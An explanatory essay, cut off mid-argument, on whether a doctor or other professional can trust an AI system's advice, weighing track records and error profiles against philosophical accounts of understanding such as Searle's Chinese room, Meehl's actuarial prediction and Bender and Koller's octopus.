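# Trusting an AI system as a professional colleague: does it matter whether it understands?

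## What trust, understanding and error profile mean here

When an AI system does part of the work of a doctor, a lawyer or an analyst, the people who depend on that work have to decide how far to trust it. Much of the disagreement about how they should decide is over whether such systems understand the subjects they give answers about, and whether that matters. The argument is mainly about large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then to follow instructions and do tasks.

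Suppose a man of seventy comes to a clinic short of breath, and a scan shows that the walls of his heart have thickened. His doctor attributes this to years of high blood pressure, the common explanation. The clinic's AI system, working from the same notes, diagnoses cardiac amyloidosis, a much rarer disease in which misfolded protein collects in the heart muscle. It briefly explains that the man had surgery for carpal tunnel syndrome in both wrists nine years ago, and that the same protein can build up there. The doctor had not thought of this. She can order further tests, which will take time, cost money and frighten the patient, or go ahead with the treatment she had planned.

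Whether a system understands heart disease is a separate question from whether that should affect what a doctor does. Doctors routinely act on thermometer readings, though nobody thinks a thermometer understands fever, and a colleague who understands the heart very well may still be a bad person to ask at the end of a thirty-hour shift. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Stratos Idreos says he expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases even if the models do not know what disease is. One could agree with him and still want to know what a system understands before acting on its advice about an unusual patient.

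### Reliance, trust and the record

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed, as people do with bridges. Most philosophers think trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), took this factor to be dependence on another person's good will. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had never counted on his good will. Other philosophers think the extra factor is a commitment or a moral obligation. A few don't distinguish trust from reliance in this way, and hold that to trust someone is to judge the risk of relying on them to be low.

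So someone who asks whether the doctor can trust the system may mean only whether she can rely on it, or may mean whatever trust involves beyond reliance, and two people who give opposite answers may not be disagreeing. The question also needs to specify what she would trust the system with. Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which one party trusts another with some particular thing that matters. The doctor might reasonably trust the system with reading a heart scan but not with choosing the dose of a drug.

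A track record is the observed successes and failures of a person or system on past cases, such as 940 correct diagnoses in 1,000. An error profile describes which cases the system gets wrong, how severe and consistent the errors are, and how much warning it gives. If most of the 60 errors in this example were false alarms that sent healthy people for an unnecessary scan, the doctor will follow a surprising answer more readily than if most were treatable diseases that the system missed while reporting high confidence.

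*Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to compute the distance as half the acceleration of gravity times the square of the time. It ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times in the table, and it gets 76%. LOOK-UP has the better track record, but the programs have different error profiles. LOOK-UP fails at any time missing from its table, while EQUATION goes wrong where air resistance matters. Someone who knew this would choose between them according to the question and might well ignore the scores.

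### Three senses of "understanding"

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who are asked which of the two programs understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks that test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time. They agree on every fact about the programs but disagree about what "understanding" means. Philosophers have given the word at least three meanings, and the doctor's question changes depending on which one is used.

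In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015), the philosopher of mind David Bourget argues that conscious experience best explains the difference between grasping a fact and merely believing it. In one of his examples, Jane has smoked for more than fifteen years, fully informed of the dangers, and quits only when a colleague who smokes develops lung cancer. She has learned nothing new about her own risk, but she now grasps it. Similarly, a pupil who knows that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth grasps this better after picturing a basketball beside an apple seed.

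If this is what the doctor is asking about, she has no way to find out, since no measure of subjective experience is widely accepted. Finding out probably wouldn't help her with the diagnosis either. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reviews, argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong. Jane's story suggests that conscious grasp moves people to act on what they already know. That could matter a good deal in someone who has to sit with a frightened patient, but it matters less for working out what is wrong with the patient's heart.

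In another sense, understanding a subject means having an internal model that mirrors it. Stephen Grimm, a co-author of *Machine understanding*, describes the model as something like a map of dependences, in which a change to one element changes others. A map of the man's illness would connect the protein to the thickened heart wall and to the wrists, and would put high blood pressure on a separate branch. Researchers have ways to look for such a model inside an AI system. Chen and colleagues cite work on a language model trained on legal sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its internal states indicated that it had recovered the state of the board and the rules.

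An AI system can have an excellent track record without a coherent model of its subject. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and several colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and 99% of the routes it gave were accurate. But when they pieced together the map those routes implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonals through the city's right-angled grid, as Vafa told the Harvard Gazette. These flaws needn't worry someone taking an ordinary journey, but they should worry someone whose journey is unlike those in the test.

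A good internal model is not sufficient for understanding either, if it doesn't guide what its holder does. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to credit a person with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in their head. Grimm's own account already includes this kind of ability, since he holds that a mind that has taken up the map properly can anticipate what follows when one element changes.

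Catherine Elgin puts such abilities first. In her view, people who grasp how things connect can apply their understanding to new cases and draw new inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines that are new to them. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Some workers can tell male chicks from female without being able to say how they do it. We might say that they know the sex of a chick, but the word "understand" fits badly. Michael Strevens picks out one ability in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), where he treats the grasp of a property as the capacity to recognise instances of it.

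This meaning is the most useful to the doctor. She can ask the system what it would have concluded if the man's wrists had been healthy, or which test result would make it drop the diagnosis. But it is hard to know how much to infer from the replies, because a few correct answers are consistent with many different abilities, some of them narrow. Developers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with agreed answers. Chen and colleagues note that even the best models can be too closely fitted to familiar benchmarks and make mistakes when the data shift slightly.

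Some philosophers think understanding requires more than ability. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) argues that practical understanding requires skills that someone has learned, can control and is responsible for having, and concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has it. Stuart also quotes Linda Zagzebski's reading of Plato, that knowing how to do something well makes one "a reliable person to consult". The doctor wants to know something close to this, whether the AI is reliable to consult, and she can investigate that without deciding whether a machine deserves praise for its skill.

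In arguments about professional work, "understanding" mostly means having an internal model of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, and the ability to use it to handle new cases, explain the subject, and say what would change if things were different. The term usually doesn't include conscious experience.

### The Chinese room and the lookup table

The doctor sees only what the system puts on her screen, so it matters a good deal what behaviour can reveal about whatever produces it. Two thought experiments from around 1980 still frame that question.

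Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, considered a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the story didn't state. For example, the story might say that a man ordered a hamburger, it arrived burned to a crisp, and he stormed out without paying, and the question might be whether he ate it. Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes out symbols, which the people outside read as answers to questions about a story. They cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He concludes that running a program, whatever the program is, can never be enough for understanding.

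Critics at Berkeley replied that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols mean. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a second system inside the man's head could understand Chinese without his knowing it. Searle accuses such people of assuming what they need to prove.

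For the doctor, Searle's remarks about a robot are more useful than the debate over the Chinese room. He grants that if a robot behaved just as a human does, it would be rational to credit it with a mind, so long as we knew nothing more about it. If we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour, he would no longer credit it with one. So behaviour is evidence of understanding, but knowledge of the mechanism can cancel that evidence. Searle denies that the room knows what its words are about, but he stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a Chinese reader loses nothing by relying on them.

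Ned Block's machine is cruder inside, and for that reason more troubling. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he uses it to argue against the idea that intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing and storing all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that open with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. The judge types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The machine's replies are sensible throughout, but any wit in them came from the programmers. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of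 a toaster".

Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but we learn nothing about the player from them. On this account, performance is misleading to the degree that it reflects someone else's intelligence. Block rules out only certain kinds of process, including the stored list, and allows that Martians with quite different mental machinery could be as intelligent as we are. One later critic, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects even this restriction and argues that the machine's failing lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in the processes behind it.

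Nobody could build the machine. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, its list would contain 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible, which is a fair argument against a definition. But the doctor is using a real machine, so the size of the list matters to her. No real system can store an answer for every possible patient, so one that does well across a wide range of new patients must contain something more compact than a list. That doesn't settle how good that something is, as the Manhattan map shows. Even if the amyloidosis diagnosis only repeats what a cardiologist once wrote about a very similar patient, it may be excellent advice for this one, but the doctor cannot tell from the screen how similar the two patients were.

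### Tools and team-mates

*Tool or Team-Mate?* (November 2026), by the German research centre RC Trust, describes AI assistants at work that analyse information, suggest solutions and help to coordinate what people do, some of which communicate in ways that resemble a human colleague. It reports on a paper that ten researchers presented in London that month. The researchers argue that "tool or team-mate?" combines three separate questions. The first is what a system does and how independently it operates, which is a matter of fact. The second is how people experience it. A system that talks naturally and volunteers suggestions may lead them to treat it as a social partner whatever the organisation's rules say. The third is how much control humans should keep and who stays accountable for the decisions, which the answers to the first two don't settle. The paper is conceptual and reports no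 new experiments, but it fits the clinic well. The system there does a task that might once have gone to a second doctor, and working with it may feel like working with one, but the doctor is still accountable for the decision to test or treat.

There are three views on what she should do with its answer. The first is that a good track record and a known error profile are all she needs, as with the thermometer. The second is that this patient may be unlike the patients in the record, so her trust in a new case has to rest on what the system understands. The third is that even a good record and understanding together do not make the system a colleague, because a colleague must also be answerable for the advice and have good intentions toward the people who depend on it.

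## The view that a track record is enough

The doctor relies on her thermometer because thermometers like it have given correct readings many times before. On the first view, the same kind of reason is enough for relying on the clinic's AI system, and she doesn't need to settle what the system understands.

### Reliable processes

A theory called process reliabilism supports this attitude. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works. Most people can't say what a retina does, but when they see a tree in front of them, they are justified in believing it is there.

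Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good espresso from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from an unreliable machine, makes another good one tomorrow more likely. They apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's predictions if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

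Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process epistemically opaque to anyone who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. A large simulation runs through far more steps than a person could check, so if justification required checking them, nobody would be justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek respond that the evidence has to come from outside the computation. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly, validate its output against measurements, look at how well the same techniques have worked before, draw on what experts know, and see whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other tracking travel between regions, put the peak at nearly the same time, though they differed by 5 to 10% on how much of the population fell ill.

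On Goldman's theory, the believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable, so a doctor who followed an excellent system on a whim would be justified. Durán and Formanek think scientific practice demands more, and that anyone who calls a method reliable should be able to give reasons. For example, if a simulation depends on random numbers, someone should have checked that the generator's numbers are random enough. The doctor needs such reasons too, because the system's reliability can't help her decide if she has no evidence of it.

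It also brings the theory closer to its main rival, internalism, on which people are justified only if they have access to the reasons behind their beliefs. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends internalism and objects that reliabilism confuses what causes a belief with what justifies it. But a doctor who has read a good validation study of the system has a reason to believe its diagnosis. That reason is about the system, and she may have none about the heart. The two sides still disagree about whether she needs both kinds of reason.

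Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to AI. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have built and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators. He describes three kinds, and one case illustrates them all. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and scientific papers, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. The first kind of indicator concerns technical performance, such as the system's error rate and the past success of its search method. The second kind concerns the system's fit with established science. BenevolentAI stored known relations among genes, diseases and drugs, and used them in its search. The third kind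 comes from scrutiny by other people. Other scientists warned that baricitinib might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, the team largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal.

None of this requires anyone to trace how the system got from its data to the drug. Durán thinks that tracing it would be the wrong kind of evidence anyway, because it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that produced it. LIME, a popular tool, can show that the sneezing and headache in a patient's notes counted toward an algorithm's prediction of flu, and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor then knows what influenced the prediction, but she still has to find out whether predictions based on such factors are usually right.

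But Durán doesn't think accuracy alone is enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish convicted criminals and wanted suspects from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Durán argues that nobody could be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, however accurate the network, because it has no connection to anything known about crime.

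A stricter believer in track records would ignore the network for a different reason, which is that it had succeeded with only one collection of photographs. Durán himself wonders whether it would do as well on a larger and more diverse one. If it failed there, its track record would be reason enough to reject it. If it somehow kept succeeding with every new population, it would be harder to explain why its answers weren't evidence, but there would still be excellent reasons not to punish anyone based on them.

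The strict version of the view counts only performance, while a broader version treats performance as the main part of a larger body of external evidence. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), the most recent statement of the broader version, treats reliability as a matter of degree and always specific to a task. Neither version requires the doctor to inspect the system's inner workings.

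### Explanations and results

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the "black box problem" is well defined. Many people think that a system has this problem when nobody can follow its workings, and that developers should solve it by making the system interpretable. But "interpretable" might refer to the prediction, the machinery that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it, and a system could be interpretable in one of these senses but not another. In a neural network, an input activates some pathway that produces an output. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who explains why they believe something by describing how their neurons are firing. The description could be completely accurate without giving anyone a reason to share the belief.

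Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination, and that they can often pursue these goals directly. For example, a hospital worried about how a system treats women can compare its error rates for women and men. Krishnan doesn't propose abandoning the idea of interpretability altogether. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes opacity more seriously but also judges it by its effects. Grote considers opacity a problem in medicine to the extent that it makes it harder to know whether a model will work elsewhere, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together.

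Her argument works better against some explanations than others. The clinic's system gave the doctor claims she can check, rather than a diagram of its circuits. She can look up the operations on the man's wrists in his notes, and the link between wrist trouble and amyloidosis in a textbook. This makes the explanation useful to her even if it leaves out how the system really reached its answer.

Doctors have often relied on a treatment's results before they could explain them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Trusting a good explanation before testing it has done a great deal of harm. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they thought that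 taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

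The comparison with drugs fits some AI systems better than others. A lithium tablet is the same substance every time, and a trial tests it for one condition. A system that reads mammograms is fairly similar, because it does one job and researchers can test it at that job before anyone relies on it. A language model that answers any question a doctor types has many uses, and a good average result across them is little evidence of how well it will do at one that nobody has tested. Even so, many of these uses can be handled the way medicine already handles drugs, by testing each use and discouraging the untested ones.

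In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) use the term "AI Fallacy" for the belief that a machine can perform as well as experts only by copying how they think. Lawyers and accountants may make a similar mistake when they feel that their own work is different because it calls for judgement. The Susskinds say they once held the belief themselves. In the 1980s they had the leading expert on an English law about hidden damage explain his reasoning, and built a program that gave advice based on it. They assumed this was the only way to match an expert. Chess champions can't explain how they find their moves, so it seemed to follow that no machine would beat one. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player might consider about a hundred in a turn.

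They suggest that professionals should ask what clients want judgement for, instead of how a machine could exercise it. Their answer is that clients want help with uncertainty. A Stanford system, for instance, compares a photograph of a skin lesion with 129,450 past cases, and does as well as leading dermatologists at telling whether the lesion is cancerous. Richard Susskind writes in a more recent book, reviewed in LLRX's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers* (2025), that professionals tend to see much more scope for AI in other people's professions than in their own.

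The Susskinds are right that unfamiliar methods can produce expert results, but the method may still affect whether those results continue. Chess is also an unusually favorable example, because everyone can see who won, while a client who gets bad advice about a will may never find out.

### Formulas, pigeons and mammograms

The oldest evidence for judging by results comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or simple statistical rules better predict what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, including his age, offence and work history, scored each as 0 or 1, and added them up. One of the 68 men who scored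 at least 16 committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below 5.

Burgess then compared his sums with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board.

| | Right when predicting success on parole | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's sum | 86% | 51% |

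The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum always produced a prediction. Adding up 21 ones and zeros takes almost no understanding of crime, yet it did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction.

Later studies have mostly found the same. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Grove and Meehl count 136 of these studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others the two were close, and Recht reports that clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. In a second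 review, of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose 100 patients look identical on paper, and 70 of them will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for all of them is right 70 times. A clinician who knows nothing further, but predicts recovery for a random 70% of them, is right only 58 times on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Recht argues more generally that if everyone works from the same data, the future resembles the past, and predictions are scored by averages, the best possible method is to predict whatever usually happened to people with the same data. He concludes that under these conditions statistical rules win almost by definition.

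Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, and most professional work is broader than that. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as "What is wrong with this man?" The studies show that good predictions don't require understanding and that experts' confidence in their own insight is a poor reason to overrule a formula, but they don't show that an AI system that can answer open-ended questions will answer them well.

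The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 to applying averages to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is a mistake to infer that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because he either will or won't, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument well. If patients were too unique for statistics to be useful, he said, doctors' experience would be useless too, since it consists of what they have seen happen to other patients.

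Pigeons can learn to identify cancer in medical images without knowing any medicine. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) rewarded pigeons with food for correctly sorting magnified images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. The birds' accuracy started at about 50%, which is chance, and reached about 85% in roughly two weeks. They did about as well on images they had never seen. When the researchers pooled the choices of several birds, accuracy rose to 99%.

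The pigeons also learned to spot the tiny calcium deposits in mammograms that can be a sign of cancer. But when the task was to judge suspicious masses in mammograms, they only memorised the training images and failed on new ones. A strict believer in track records can cite both results, because the experimenters found out what the birds could and couldn't do by testing them on new images, without settling what a pigeon understands about cancer. Scores on the familiar images alone would not have revealed the difference.

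The best evidence about an AI system in actual use comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, January 2026). Radiologists working with an AI system detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

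The trial also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. These matter because they are cancers the programme failed to catch in time, whereas some of the extra cancers found at screening may grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported readings find more cancers, but it does not establish how much the women benefit. It produced these findings without testing whether the system understands breast tissue.

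The trial measured how radiologists and an AI system did together. That is the right thing to measure if they are going to work together, because it is hard to predict how a pair will do from how each does alone. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people with AI help often did better than people without it, but on average did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. On their account, a patient is justified in accepting a joint diagnosis if the way the doctor and the system work together is reliable. So even a perfect file on the clinic's system would leave out how well doctors do when they use it, which the patient should want to know.

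### Output that anyone can check

Sometimes a track record is unnecessary because people can check the answer itself. In November 2026 a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem means that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

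The proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The certificate would be just as reliable if the model had guessed, copied, or reasoned in a way that no human could follow. A reader who relies on it has to trust Lean and be sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but doesn't have to trust the model. Human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it, as Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026). Their understanding is valuable to mathematicians, who want to know why things are true, but it wasn't needed to establish the theorem.

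Little professional work is as easy to check as this, though a good deal of it is partly checkable. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI system cites and see whether it supports the point it is cited for. The doctor can order tests for amyloidosis. She needs much less confidence in the diagnosis to order tests than to start treatment, only enough to justify the cost and the fright to the patient. But a check covers only what is in the system's answer. Looking up every case in a legal brief won't reveal one that the system left out, and if the system had also given high blood pressure as the man's only diagnosis, the doctor would have had nothing to test. She has to rely on the system's track record for omissions.

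### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known problem with formulas. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance close to zero. The formula has a good record, but it is plainly wrong this time because its data don't include the broken leg.

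Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but replied that once the clinician has made a prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially", meaning that we can count how often he is right when he departs from the formula. With yes-or-no predictions, every override turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one, so overriding improves accuracy only in cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time. If it is normally wrong 10% of the time, the odds of an error start at one to nine, so the new fact must be more than nine times as likely to turn up when the formula is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but an impression that Glotz looked tired on Thursday doesn't. A clinician who treats both as reasons to overrule the formula may well do worse than someone who never overrules it.

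A second reply is to give the formula more data. In 1954 this was difficult, and Meehl thought the statistical methods of the time couldn't detect the unusual. But Recht points out that language models can now process whole health records. In the clinic, it was the AI system that noticed the odd fact about the wrists, while the doctor went by the usual pattern.

She may still know something that the system doesn't, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Perhaps the man once told her that he spent thirty years working with a pneumatic drill, which can damage the wrists without any misfolded protein, and nobody wrote it down. She should tell the system, if she can, and see whether its answer changes. If she can't, Meehl's test doesn't help her much with this patient. It can show whether her overrides are worth making in general, but she has probably never overruled a diagnosis of amyloidosis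 because of a drill. People don't need statistics on injured professors to know that Glotz will stay at home, either, because they understand how a broken leg limits someone. Those who think that trust in new cases depends on understanding emphasize this point.

### Reliable at what?

To call a process reliable, we have to specify the kind of task it is reliable at. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this objection to reliabilism in 1998 as the "generality problem", and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) raises it again in a discussion of language models. The diagnosis of the man in the clinic can be described as an AI system answering a medical question, as this system diagnosing heart disease from written notes, or as this system diagnosing amyloidosis in a man of seventy after surgery on both wrists. The system might be right 94% of the time at the first,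 80% of the time at the second, and have no record at the third. If the description is so narrow that only this patient fits it, the system's reliability is either 100% or zero, and nobody will know which until the test results arrive. Reliabilism alone doesn't settle which figure the doctor should use.

Engineers deal with this by specifying the tasks and conditions before they count failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it will complete a specified number of future tasks without failure in a specified domain and setting. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) adds that the users must be specified too, since people can have quite different experiences with the same highly ranked model. He also distinguishes tests for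 finding faults from tests for measuring reliability. To measure reliability, a clinic would try the system on the kinds of patients the clinic sees, in the same proportions, even if this revealed fewer faults than a set of deliberately difficult cases.

A system's role also changes what has to be measured. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, working on puzzles about stacking blocks. As a planner, it produced valid plans for 40 of 100 problems, so its estimated reliability is 0.40. Measuring its reliability as a judge of plans takes two figures, how often it accepts bad plans and how often it rejects good ones, and neither can be calculated from the 0.40.

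When people skip this step, they can badly misread an accurate system. Durán discusses a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk, and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. The model reliably predicted what happens to patients who get the usual treatment. A doctor who thought it predicted who could safely go without that treatment would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. A reliabilist would say the mistake is to treat a record on one task as a record on another, and that the model should be tested on the task the doctor has.

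Reliabilists can also point out that human experts raise the same problem. A cardiologist has one success rate for heart disease in general and another for amyloidosis, yet patients still manage to choose cardiologists. They look for a set of past cases similar enough to their own to be relevant and large enough to provide a track record. Choosing that set is hard, and it is hardest for patients like the man in the clinic, because the descriptions that fit him best cover the fewest past cases.

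## The view that trust in new cases rests on understanding

A track record is least informative about patients as unusual as the man in the clinic, so some people say the doctor should ask whether the system understands heart disease. Sceptics among them hold that language models understand nothing they write about and don't deserve the trust given to a colleague. Others hold that models partly understand some subjects, and that researchers can find out which ones by looking inside the models.

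### The sceptics' argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks and sounds, from its meaning, which they treat as the relation between forms and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation because it encounters only the forms.

"Climbing towards NLU" describes two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are,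 so it can't help. Its earlier messages made sense to her only because she interpreted them as meaningful.

The octopus does well in ordinary conversation but fails in an emergency, roughly as the doctor fears the clinic's system will. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people readily imagine a mind behind fluent text, so the fluency of the chatbots now on sale is no reason to give them professional work.

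One reply is that much of a word's meaning comes from its connections with other words and ideas, which a model can learn from text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue along these lines in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). The doctor probably learned most of what she knows about amyloidosis from books, and she has never seen a misfolded protein. But before she opened those books she had a body and a lifetime of seeing people fall ill, and a sceptic will say that this experience gave the words their meaning.

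Text can also carry the structure of the things it is about. The Manhattan model described earlier was trained only on lists of turns between a start and a destination, yet Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate street map inside it. They also investigated the separate question of why its routes still implied roads that don't exist. The model doesn't understand what a street is for, but this doesn't matter to a passenger who only wants to know where to turn.

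The octopus argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone, and Bender and Koller accept that other kinds of data could change the conclusion. Many current models also learn from images and from feedback about whether they completed a task. Later evidence also counts against the argument's prediction about new situations, since the system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture gave a useful answer that no earlier text contained. A sceptic may still be right that the system meant nothing by its proof. But the doctor wants to know whether the clinic's system is right about the man's heart, so a lack of meaning is a problem for her only if it leads to mistakes.

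### Why a good score doesn't settle an unusual case

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, develop in detail the view that models understand in part. They reject the sceptics' claim that models don't understand at all, and the habit of applying the human idea of understanding to models unchanged. They also reject indifference to whether models understand, citing Krishnan's paper against interpretability as an example of it. They think a doctor with a puzzling patient needs to care about the question.

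Suppose two models each score 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses. One connects symptoms with their causes, while the other relies on superficial cues that happen to work on the test questions. A doctor should trust the first much more with an unusual patient, but the scores give her no reason to. Good results on several benchmarks would help, but Queloz and Beckmann think they still wouldn't guarantee that a model is right about a new patient.

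The doctor could ask instead how the system has done with real patients like this one. Queloz and Beckmann reply that which patients are like him depends on what is wrong with him. If amyloidosis has thickened the walls of his heart, the relevant past cases are other people with amyloidosis, and the operations on his wrists matter. If the cause is high blood pressure, the relevant cases are thousands of ordinary patients, whether or not they had wrist operations. She consulted the system to find out which condition he has, so she can't use its answer to decide whether to trust it.

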